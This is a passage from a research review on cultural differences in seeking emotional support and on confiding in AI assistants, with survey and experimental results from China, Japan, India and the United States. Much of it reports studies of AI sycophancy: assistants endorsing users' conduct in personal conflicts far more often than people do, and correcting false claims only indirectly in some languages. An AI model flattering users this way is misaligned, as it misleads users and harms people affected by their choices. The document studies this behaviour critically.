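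The theories don't settle the question either. The Indian results fit Kitayama and colleagues' claim that South Asians use argument to settle conflicts. But people can feel responsible for guiding a friend without feeling free to criticise them. Face theory implies that this freedom also depends on who is speaking. An older aunt might tell the user bluntly to apologise, while a younger cousin who agrees with her says nothing. Studies that ask only about friends of similar standing would miss this difference.

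Indirect disagreement also works only if the other person notices it. When an American friend says "you know her best", the user may think the friend agrees with the accusation, although the friend thinks it was unfair. A Chinese friend might ask whether the sister had been ill that month, and mean it as a criticism. People who grew up with the same habits may understand such hints easily, but the advice studies described here did not test this.

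## Whether findings about friends and family apply to AI assistants

Most explanations of why people hold back from asking for support depend on what the other person might think or have to give up. A friend who hears about a quarrel, for example, has feelings and limited time, and may have a relative who will ask about it. These explanations may not apply to an AI assistant, which has no place in the family and no friendship to protect.

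### Two rival predictions

If people keep problems to themselves because they worry about their relationships, they should find it easier to confide in an assistant. Telling an aunt about a quarrel with a sister takes up the aunt's evening and may lower her opinion of the user, and she may repeat it to the sister. Listening doesn't take up an assistant's evening, and the assistant doesn't know the sister. The people who confide least in friends might therefore confide most in an assistant.

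The rival prediction is that they will stay quiet. Someone who learned as a child to keep troubles private may do so out of habit, whoever is listening, or putting distress into words may be unpleasant in itself. In the cortisol experiment, writing a letter asking for support distressed Asian and Asian American students. That result fits either prediction, because they were writing to someone close and may have worried about being a burden.

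To separate the predictions, researchers need to compare how much people in two cultures tell a friend with how much they tell an assistant. Schug and colleagues found that American students would tell a friend more than Japanese students would. Under the first prediction, this gap should shrink or reverse with an assistant, and the people with the strongest relationship concerns should change most. Their caution should also return if they learn that someone they know could read the conversation. Under the second prediction, the gap should stay about the same. If describing a problem is itself uncomfortable, people who describe one to an assistant should also feel worse than people who chat to it about something else.

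The gap could also shrink because Americans confide less, even if the Japanese students are as reserved as before. According to the theory of relational mobility, Americans confide partly to strengthen friendships they might otherwise lose. They have no such reason to confide in an assistant, so they might tell it less than they tell a friend.

In the online survey by Zheng and colleagues, relationship concerns and lower empathic concern, which may make people expect a refusal, together accounted for less than half of the gap in support seeking between Japanese and European American adults. An assistant that removed both obstacles would leave most of that gap in place. The 2004 figures from Taylor and colleagues imply a much larger change. Both estimates assume that these obstacles cause the reluctance to seek support.

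### Attitudes to chatbots in Canada, China, Japan and the United States

Folk, Wu and Heine (2025, *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*) studied attitudes to social chatbots, which people talk to for company. Their first study compared 419 students of East Asian descent with 256 of European descent at a Canadian university. The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend and a stranger. They then read a text exchange in which someone came to feel close to either a chatbot or another person. The words were the same in both versions.

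The table shows how much more favourably each group viewed the human than the chatbot, in standard deviations.

| Measure | East Asian descent | European descent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected enjoyment, friend over chatbot | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Expected enjoyment, stranger over chatbot | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Approval of the exchange they read | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Less unnerved by the exchange they read | 0.62 | 0.99 |

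Both groups favoured the human on every measure, but students of East Asian descent did so less strongly. Those born outside Canada also expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot slightly more than those born there (2.83 against 2.56). The result for approval disappeared when the researchers added back 244 students who had misidentified whether the exchange involved a chatbot or a person.

The second study had 360 participants in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China, who answered in their own languages. Chinese participants expected to enjoy a chatbot's company more than a stranger's, while American participants expected the opposite. Americans also approved more of a bond with a person than of one with a chatbot, by 0.60 standard deviations. The difference among Chinese participants was only 0.18 and could be due to chance.

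Japanese participants were also keener than Americans on talking to a chatbot relative to a person. But reading about someone else bonding with a chatbot affected their approval and unease no more or less than it affected Americans'. The headline of Setionago's (2025) summary of the research, *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, is therefore too broad. It fits the Chinese participants better than the Japanese, and the "Westerners" were students in Canada and adults in the United States.

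Folk and colleagues tested whether anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things, explained these attitudes. In the first study, their general measure of it did not. They then tried a single question from that measure, about how much consciousness the average robot has. It accounted for 0.06 points of the difference in expected enjoyment, about a ninth, and left 0.49 unexplained. Because they picked this question after the main test had failed, the result is more likely to be due to chance.

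The second study gave better evidence. The researchers wrote a new scale about technology and registered their prediction in advance. Chinese and Japanese participants anthropomorphised technology more than Americans did, and this partly accounted for how much they expected to enjoy a chatbot, even when the researchers controlled for exposure to advanced technology. Exposure also does not seem to explain the Japanese result, because Japanese and American participants reported similar amounts. But the researchers measured exposure with one question, which was not specifically about chatbots. In research on chatbot news services in Japan and the United States, however, American users were more likely to anthropomorphise than Japanese users.

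If anthropomorphism is the explanation, it fits poorly with the first prediction. A chatbot is a safe listener because it doesn't judge users and isn't burdened by their problems. But users who see a mind in it might worry about boring it or losing its respect, so they could like chatbots more and still hold back from telling them about a quarrel. Folk and colleagues did not ask about confiding problems, and none of their participants talked to a chatbot as part of the research.

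### What chatbot users value and post about

Scherr, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the use of AI chatbots as context alignment*, surveyed 5,096 people who already used chatbots. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of five places in July and August 2024. They set quotas for age and gender, but the samples do not represent the general population. The table shows how often people used their main chatbot, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (almost every day), and which chatbot was most popular.

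| Place | Users surveyed | Frequency of use | Most popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1,016 | 6.31 | Xiao AI (35%) |
| Hong Kong | 1,020 | 5.92 | ChatGPT (26%) |
| United States | 995 | 5.50 | ChatGPT (33%) |
| Germany | 994 | 5.27 | ChatGPT (48%) |
| Japan | 1,071 | 5.14 | ChatGPT (42%) |

Users rated whether expressing their thoughts to the chatbot brought relief and whether they could do so without being judged. Mainland Chinese users rated this kind of emotional help especially highly, and Hong Kong users rated it slightly lower. Users in Germany and Japan were less enthusiastic about chatbots in general.

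Japan's position doesn't fit the first prediction well. Japanese adults had stronger relationship concerns than Americans or Indians, so the prediction implies that they would value a private listener more than most. Relational mobility doesn't predict the order either, because Hong Kong and Japan both scored low on it but differ here.

The survey is an imperfect test, though. Mainland Chinese users rated nearly every feature highly, so some of the difference may come from a greater tendency to agree with survey statements. They also used chatbots most, and many had a different kind of product in mind, Xiao AI, which resembles Apple's voice assistant Siri. People who never used a chatbot for emotional help could say so instead of giving a rating, so the averages leave out some of the most reluctant people.

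One result from the same survey does fit the first prediction. Scherr and colleagues expected the feeling of someone being present and the feeling of privacy to attract users separately, but users' answers about the two were correlated. They call the combination "private social presence", meaning responsive company without the exposure that comes with another person. Each extra point on this measure raised the odds of using a chatbot in public places by about half. Still, people might value private company without having anything painful to confide.

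The figures showing low AI use in Japan may also be out of date, at least for young people. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, described by Gault (2026) in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, found that about 35 per cent in Japan and Italy used AI daily, compared with almost 40 per cent in Brazil and 20 per cent in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. These differences do not match a division between East and West. They also make it hard to compare attitudes without allowing for experience, because people who talk to a chatbot every day know better what it can do and may feel less odd about it.

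Records of what people write avoid some of the problems with ratings. Scherr and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Chin and others of more than 150,000 conversations with SimSimi, a social chatbot. Users in Indonesia, India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand had more emotional conversations about depression than users in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Users in the three Western countries used it more to share sensitive matters around mental health or death. Neither group was clearly more open, and the Asian group did not include anyone from China, Japan or Korea.

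Ng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ExpressionCueLens*, analysed about 3,500 posts about AI companions on Reddit and on XiaoHongShu, a Chinese social media platform. XiaoHongShu users expressed more vulnerability and emotion, while Reddit users referred more to time and to the companion's body. This would be surprising if Chinese users were generally averse to putting distress into words, but the posts are public accounts of private conversations, and people who keep their troubles to themselves are unlikely to publish them. Ng and colleagues attribute the differences to platform norms as well as culture, and comparing two platforms cannot separate these causes.

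### Whether burden and face still matter

The first prediction has better support from people's own reasons for using AI. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had turned to AI for emotional support. The most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4 per cent), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0 per cent). Only 40.1 per cent said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, which means many had someone they trusted and chose not to talk to them. One participant expected to have to be useful to other people in return for their comfort, which resembles the debt that exchange norms create.

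The figures were lower in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who had used AI during a mental health crisis, where 33 per cent mentioned judgement and 26 per cent mentioned burden. Neither survey compared cultures, and both left out people who had considered talking to an AI but decided against it, the group the second prediction is about. Varadarajan and colleagues offered more answers about other people than about the cost or availability of care, which may have led more respondents to choose answers about other people. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a similar preference in a study of 11 countries, in which most young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

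Some of the reluctance to seek support seems to carry over to AI assistants. *Perceptions of AI-CBT* (2026) reports interviews with Chinese postgraduates about chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy. Many liked being able to use one late at night without stigma. But one student, who thought such chatbots were good for people who don't want to talk to others, said "I still feel strange using it". Another feared that classmates would think something was wrong if they found out.

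The second student still worried about face with the chatbot, but the fear was of what classmates would think of the chatbot rather than what a listener would think of the problem. Privacy then matters more than whether the listener is human. A user on a shared family computer may be no freer to describe the quarrel than one sitting opposite the aunt. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, a study of Chinese students, suggests that concern for face leads anxious people to trust chatbots because chatbots don't judge. The researchers call this idea speculation, and they did not measure concern for face.

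Experiments can compare listeners more directly. In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025), the same people answered personal questions from a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. The three experiments had 26, 27 and 61 participants. A version with students in Kyoto and Delaware would show whether the gap between countries depends on the listener. It would need many more participants to detect whether the size of that gap changes with the listener. Until researchers run one, results from one country are a poor guide to another. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) included only participants in the United States, and its authors warn that the findings may not hold where people have other habits of disclosure.

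On present evidence, the strong form of the first prediction looks doubtful, mainly because of Japan. The strong form of the second looks wrong, because many people in China and elsewhere tell chatbots about their distress. An assistant could still help individuals with strong relationship concerns in every country without much changing the order of the countries.

### What implicit support from a machine could mean

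Strictly speaking, an assistant can provide implicit support only to a user who has a relationship with it, and many users would deny having one. It could still do some of what friends do when they give such support.

*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) covers about a million social media posts from the United States and China. About 16.8 per cent of the Chinese posts and 3.7 per cent of the American ones were about social interaction with an assistant, such as jokes, greetings and games. One Chinese user described playing a word game with "classmate Xiaoai". These posts show that people enjoy an assistant's company, but they do not show that it comforts people when they are upset.

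If chatting about a film calms the user, it may do so by distracting them, as writing about campus landmarks may have done for some students in the cortisol experiment. Distraction could help for an evening, but it would not replace the comfort of knowing that one has a family.

An assistant can also give practical help without asking about feelings. A user might request a rota for their father's hospital visits without mentioning why their sister isn't on it. If the assistant guessed at a quarrel and offered sympathy, it would be giving explicit, unsolicited support. Such a reply would destroy what Xiao and Calvo (2026), in *AI as Relational Translator*, call "protective ambiguity". They write about first-generation East Asian migrants, for whom "I'm fine" may conceal distress but may also be a deliberate way of keeping it private. They propose that the system treat its interpretation as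 a guess and let the user confirm it. But even a gentle question makes the user either disclose the problem or deny it.

Third, the assistant could remind the user of other people. While planning the visits, it might ask who usually comes to Sunday dinner or help choose a present for a nephew. This is closest to the original meaning, because the comfort comes from the user's own relationships and the assistant only brings them to mind. It might backfire when those relationships are the source of the trouble, since a user who has just fallen out with the sister may not want to think about Sunday dinner.

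An AI assistant can also suggest that the user contact someone. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose AI had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). These suggestions may not have caused the contact, because people with good friends may prompt more of them by mentioning their friends. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting anyone. Xiao and Calvo propose a system designed to encourage users to contact other people and would judge it by whether users come to need it less, but they have not yet tested it with users.

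### Sparing relationships or replacing them

People who expect to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot may not benefit from it. Chinese adults, for example, might look forward to one more than Americans do but feel no better afterwards. Immediate relief is also an incomplete measure of benefit, because the conversation may affect how the user gets on with other people.

A user who has told an assistant about a quarrel may then enjoy dinner at an aunt's house without raising it. For someone who finds comfort in relationships but dislikes disclosing problems within them, confiding in an assistant and spending time with family could be better than either alone. Most of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed were combining sources of help, since 71.3 per cent were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, but 16.3 per cent used no support except AI.

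The danger of seeking support from an AI assistant is that the user may spend less time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed people twice, states in its full title that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being "through lower human interaction". This is what we would expect if chatbots replaced human contact. However, the researchers measured contact with one question about time spent with people in person, which misses phone calls and messages. Having friends move away could also cause a person to see people less, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. Gallup likewise found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

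Less contact would matter most to people who rely on implicit support, because they get it by being with others. They would lose little of it if they only confided in an assistant instead of in people, but a good deal if they also spent their idle evenings with it. A chatbot designed for company competes with friends and family for that time. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose AI had encouraged them to keep talking relied on it more and were somewhat more likely to use it in place of human support (correlations of .24 and .19). An assistant that always takes the user's side might also make relatives seem difficult by comparison.

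People who confide only in an assistant may keep believing, mistakenly, that others would be unwilling to help, because they never ask and find out. Zheng thinks such doubts keep some Japanese people quiet, and Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people also overestimated how inconvenient helping would be.

Friends may also miss signs that someone needs help. Most of the Japanese students surveyed by Hashimoto and colleagues said they would not step in unless a friend asked, so a person who stays silent already depends on someone noticing. If talking to an assistant makes that person seem calmer, even an attentive friend has less to notice.

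## How much today's assistants agree, and how this differs by language

Someone who asks an assistant about a family quarrel will probably hear more agreement than someone who asks a relative. In English, assistants endorse what users did in personal disputes far more often than people do when they answer the same questions. In experiments with American adults, users whose actions an assistant endorsed felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise than users whose actions it criticised. Evidence from other languages is scarcer and mostly concerns factual mistakes, where readers may miss a correction because assistants often surround it with polite phrases.

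### How researchers measure agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also compared models with people, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. The researchers gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. Another language model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the person asking had done or planned to do.

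They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, so a model that endorses the writer's conduct contradicts the majority.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) included a test that depends less on which side the readers took. They gave a model each conflict twice, once from each side, and counted how often it found neither narrator at fault. If an assistant tells both a user and the user's sister that they did nothing wrong, after hearing each one's version of the same conflict, it has probably flattered one of them. But the model could only answer that the narrator was or was not at fault, so the test doesn't account for conflicts in which nobody was.

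Yu and Rau instead measured people's impressions. They showed people replies at each of their five levels of validation and asked them to rate statements such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective". Ratings rose with the level, with an especially large jump between mildly supportive replies and ones that sided strongly with the user. People can apparently tell support from flattery, at least when they read about someone else's conflict.

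The human replies to the advice questions came from popular Reddit commenters and professional columnists. Cheng, Lee and colleagues noted in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), that these writers probably reflect American norms. Readers in Seoul or Mysore might have voted differently on some of the posts.

### How often assistants take the user's side

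People endorsed the writer's conduct in 39 per cent of the general advice questions, while the models did so in about 87 per cent on average. The models also endorsed the writer in 51 per cent of the Reddit posts where readers had blamed the writer. They endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, including pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work.

Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as models affirming users "49% more often than humans", a figure journalists have interpreted in different ways. It makes sense only as percentage points. The paper's charts label each model with its difference from the human rate, and the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, so a percentage increase cannot be calculated for them. On the general questions, a relative increase of 49 per cent would have given the models a rate of about 58 per cent instead of 87.

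The 87 per cent rate excludes replies that neither endorsed nor disapproved, so only 885 of the 3,027 general questions counted towards it for a typical model. An assistant that usually lays out options could therefore score very high if it supports the user on the few occasions when it takes a side.

Yu and Rau tested ten more recent models, five American and five Chinese, on 20 real conflicts. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 gave the most sycophantic replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the least. GLM and Doubao are Chinese and Gemini is American, so a developer's country is a poor guide to how sycophantic its model is. Replies were more sycophantic for personal conflicts than for conflicts at work. The same ten models rated the replies in this part of the study, and some were stricter than others.

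### Chat apps and developer access

Most of these figures may not describe what ordinary users see. People usually talk to an assistant through an app or website, where the company can add hidden instructions, but researchers mostly use an interface for developers. According to a review cited by Klem and Peters, 96 per cent of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on developer access.

Klem and Peters sent the same Reddit conflicts to four models by both routes. They scored the replies with measures from *ELEPHANT*, the test of social sycophancy. These measures record whether a reply validates the user, softens its criticism, accepts the user's account of the situation, or clears both sides of a conflict. The table shows the average percentage of sycophantic results across these measures.

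| Model | Chat app or website | Developer access |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6 | 63.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4 | 47.1 |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the version that the public uses. But these averages combine what a reply judges with how it is phrased, so a reply that tells the user the accusation was unfair can still count as sycophantic if it does so gently. This matters for Claude, whose largest difference was in softened criticism (31 percentage points). ChatGPT's largest differences were in accepting the user's account (30 points) and clearing both sides (24 points), which are closer to judgement.

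DeepSeek cleared both sides in 82.3 per cent of conflicts through developer access but in 43.0 per cent on its website. Klem and Peters suggest that the website's consistency may reflect Chinese culture's emphasis on social harmony. This is hard to accept because the same Chinese company provides both routes. Different hidden instructions would be a simpler explanation, though the study could not identify the cause.

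### What agreement does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then tested how endorsement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 US adults, all fluent in English. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that did one or the other. The table shows how ratings after endorsement differed from ratings after criticism, on seven-point scales. "Repair" means apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

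| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. But the effects also appeared in participants' letters to the other person. After criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after endorsement.

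Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the assistant more, and their ratings of how likely they were to use it again were 13 per cent higher in both the first experiment and the live chat.

The first experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how right participants felt or how willing they were to make repairs. This suggests that judgement and manner can be separated, and that an assistant that warmly told the user the accusation was unfair could have much the same influence as one that said so coldly.

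In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had written it, but they were not influenced by it more. Telling users they are talking to a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from its influence.

All three experiments are limited because they compared endorsement only with criticism. The gap could arise because endorsement makes people surer of themselves, because criticism makes them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

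Later experiments that did include a neutral assistant suggest that criticism may account for a good part of the gap. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either an agreeing or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, those with the agreeing assistant did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those with the neutral one. In a longer experiment from the same project, people with an agreeing assistant were more certain of their views than those with a challenging one, but not reliably more certain than those with a neutral one. These studies did not ask about apologising, so they don't overturn the earlier result, but they make it less clear that an assistant has to agree openly to leave a user's mind unchanged.

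### Agreement and close relationships

The same project studied how an agreeing assistant affects the way people see their friends and families. Its five main studies, all conducted in the United States, had 3,075 participants in total. In the first, 228 people described a personal situation and rated the kinds of support they would want, either from someone close to them or from an AI. They wanted much more emotional support (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations) and more recognition of their strengths (0.64) from a person than from an AI. Their ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ detectably.

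In the second study, 391 people discussed a situation with either an agreeing or a neutral assistant. The agreeing assistant scored higher on emotional support (0.54) and on recognition of strengths (0.73), but no higher on advice. So it mainly provided the kinds of support people had said they would rather get from someone close to them.

A third study found two small effects. After talking to the agreeing assistant, participants thought that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take more effort (0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). Someone who might have rung an aunt about the quarrel could therefore have less reason to do so.

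To see whether such effects last, the researchers followed 1,364 adults for three weeks. Those assigned to an assistant had 12 conversations with it about topics chosen because uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral assistant, the agreeing one narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from AI and from those close to them by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. Participants with the agreeing assistant felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

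They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others and felt no less understood by them. The researchers think the assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. This is plausible, but satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the 0.19-point difference is small. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the difference would grow.

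Friends often hear more than one side of each other's quarrels, and when they are wrong, other people may be there to object. An assistant's flattery is usually private, as Du and colleagues point out, so nobody else is there to question it. If people also feel they have talked enough, they may never hear the objection a friend would have raised.

### Accuracy and approval

Evidence suggests that the most flattering assistant is not necessarily the most popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was strongly sycophantic.

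They first tested the versions without human participants. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accurate version still ended with the right answer on 81.9 per cent of questions, compared with 59.6 per cent for the baseline, 44.7 per cent for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one. All four did about equally well on ordinary test questions without this pressure, so the gap came from how readily they gave in rather than from differences in knowledge.

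Next, 200 people in the United States each discussed three political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. The table compares the accurate version with the baseline on five-point scales.

| Rating | Accurate version | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 |

People also found the accurate version less respectful than the others. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. An ordinary assistant may already agree so much that extra flattery doesn't improve these ratings.

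The accurate version changed people's opinions about as often as the others did. People ended up less confident in their view in 13.9 per cent of its discussions, compared with 3.6 per cent for the baseline, but this result became uncertain after correcting for the number of tests. In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants to improve emails. The accurate version led people to add the most text, but the finished emails were of about the same quality in every group. So people lost little by using a more agreeable assistant, at least for short and fairly easy tasks.

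Naveed and Fain did not show that people dislike accuracy, because they measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinion. Their instructions also changed the assistant's manner along with its judgement, so users may have objected to the accurate version's bluntness. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement affected how participants rated the quality of a reply, but tone did not, so some of the approval does seem to depend on the judgement itself.

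Yu and Rau found a limit to this approval. Their participants, 501 for personal conflicts and 502 for conflicts at work, rated neutral or mildly supportive replies as the most trustworthy and competent. They rated critical and strongly sycophantic replies lower on both. In personal conflicts, though, they found the most effusive replies warmer than the sycophantic ones.

This can be reconciled with the other results if people prefer moderate support to both criticism and gushing praise. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 Americans tried agreeing, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeing one. That assistant had the same instructions about tone as the others, so it was probably far from effusive.

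Participants who chose the agreeable assistant said more often that it understood them best, whereas those who chose the challenging assistant said more often that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of the participants preferred an assistant that did not simply agree, and training on everyone's pooled choices would tend to override that preference.

### Beyond American participants

Apart from Yu and Rau, who do not state their participants' country, all of these experiments on users took place in English with people in the United States. The participants in the three-week study matched the US census on ethnicity, so they will have included some Asian Americans. But the researchers planned to check whether the effects varied with social ties, agreeableness and trust in AI, not with ethnic background. Citing Taylor and colleagues, they warn that the effects could differ in size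 or even direction where norms about social support differ.

The earlier findings on friends and families are compatible with effects in either direction. An agreeing assistant might appeal more to Japanese people who worry about burdening others, but replace fewer of their conversations with friends, because they already confide in friends less. Indian adults, who mostly gave friends direct advice, might see an assistant that challenges them as responsible rather than disrespectful. The American results are not enough to predict which of these would happen.

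### Corrections in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models correct factual errors in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The researchers turned exam questions into 537 false statements and used the same ones in each language. In some prompts, they asked the model whether a statement was true. In others, a student asking for search terms or a professor asking for academic papers mentioned the false statement in passing. These requests are closer to ordinary use, because people seldom ask an assistant to check what they already believe.

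A language model then marked the phrases that responded to the false statement and labelled each as explicit refutation (saying that the statement is false), indirect pushback (hedging, for example by calling it "an oversimplification"), praise or confirmation. Native speakers of each language checked a sample of the labels. The labelling model was generally least reliable on indirect pushback, so small differences between languages in that category deserve little weight.

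When the statement came up in passing, the models pushed back in 65.3 per cent of their replies. Four of the seven models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 E4B and two versions of Qwen 3.5) explicitly refuted it less often in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English. Across all seven models, most replies that pushed back in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba did so only indirectly.

Both affirmation and pushback appeared in 29.4 per cent of the replies, usually with the affirmation first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60.1 per cent. The models also deferred to authority, pushing back less on a false statement from a textbook than on the same statement from a friend.

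Two other studies cited by the paper found that models were more sycophantic outside English, but another, by Palnitkar and others, found that models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English. The effect of language is probably less consistent than the results for these four models suggest.

### Courtesy or lost information

Indirect corrections might be polite and still clear to readers of Chinese, Hindi or Yoruba. The researchers note that the pattern fits a common distinction between high-context cultures, where people are said to leave more unsaid, and low-context ones such as Germany. On this view, a blunt refutation would threaten the user's face, and a hint would correct the user more politely.

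Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi, although research cited in the paper describes praise as more restrained in South and East Asia than in the United States. Indian adults' advice to friends was direct, which gives no reason to think they expect hints, though they did not write it in Hindi. The models may have learned an outsider's idea of politeness, or they may just write less well in Hindi.

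Counting phrases is not enough to answer the question, so the researchers also tested 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese, whom they recruited through an online platform. They left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models did not reliably write natural-sounding text in those languages. The English speakers lived in the United States, but the others could live anywhere, so the Chinese speakers do not represent people in China.

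For each of five false statements, participants rated how accurate it was, read a model's reply, picked out useful search terms and then rated the statement again. Each person saw only one kind of reply: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made people more doubtful of the statement. Even then, they rated fewer than half of the false statements as inaccurate (46.7 per cent in English and 43.8 per cent in German), compared with about 29 per cent in both languages after indirect pushback alone. Participants were looking for search terms, and replies to such requests averaged nearly 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback.

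Among Chinese speakers, the only replies that reliably changed beliefs affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. Chinese speakers may take praise as a sign that a correction is coming. If they were simply better at reading hints, indirect pushback alone should also have worked, but it did not.

The result may well be due to chance, since only about 25 readers in each language saw each kind of reply. The Chinese speakers were also better educated on average, and the statements and replies differed between languages. The result is enough to justify testing more Chinese readers, but too weak to support writing corrections this way.

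This study did not measure what Hindi and Yoruba readers understood. If an assistant corrects a student indirectly in Hindi, the correction could be both polite and clear, or the student could miss it and go into the exam unaware of the mistake.

Whether any of this carries over to personal advice is also uncertain. A reader can later check a false statement about astronomy, but a hint about the sister may be the only sign that the assistant disagrees. None of the tests of endorsement described above compared languages, so they do not show whether an assistant would agree more if someone described the quarrel in Hindi or Chinese rather than English.

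## Whether one level of agreement and challenge can suit everyone

In English, assistants endorse people's conduct far more often than other people do, which is a good reason to make them less agreeable. But the same lower level may not suit everyone. That depends on whether it applies to an assistant's judgement or its manner.

### What a single target would fix

A fixed rate of agreement makes no sense when an assistant is judging whether users behaved well. Suppose a developer decided that its assistant should disagree with users in 30 per cent of family quarrels. If only 10 per cent of those users had behaved badly, the assistant would have to criticise many people who had done nothing wrong. If 60 per cent had behaved badly, it would have to excuse half of them.

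A developer can instead apply the same standard to everyone, so that the same facts always lead to the same view of whether an accusation was fair. The assistant might still agree with users more often in one country than in another, because people in the two countries ask about different quarrels. Its recommendations might also differ, because a frank phone call could repair the relationship with one sister and cause a lasting break with another. A good adviser takes that into account whatever the standard.

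A single target for manner would mean using the same directness, warmth and order of points with every user. This is much harder to defend, because people may understand the same words differently.

Whether to voice an objection at all falls between judgement and manner. If an assistant keeps quiet about an unfair accusation, the user learns no more than if it had agreed, even though the silence may seem tactful. An omission should count as a matter of judgement if it would change what the user believes or does.

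### The case for one standard

The simplest argument for a single level is that facts are the same for every user. If a user's sister pays for their father's medicine, the claim that she does nothing is false in both Seoul and Chicago. This argument applies to much personal advice, because most quarrels are partly about facts, such as who visited and what someone meant by a message, but it doesn't settle what sisters owe each other.

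The sister also has a stake in the reply. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, fewer people apologised or admitted fault after endorsement than after criticism, so flattery could make the user less likely to apologise to her. She is not in the conversation, and the user's wish for gentle treatment doesn't bind her. She may share the user's culture and prefer that nobody mention the quarrel again. If so, the user has good reason to bring her dinner instead of discussing it, but that doesn't make the accusation fair.

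Equal treatment supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which the assistant must give the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem the same mark whether the user's name is Mike or Maria. By the same reasoning, it should not excuse an accusation by someone called Haruto that it would criticise if it came from someone called Emily. A softer standard for Haruto would also be condescending, since it assumes that he can't cope with an objection. But equal treatment doesn't require identical words, because a blunt correction that informs one reader may humiliate another and so help them less.

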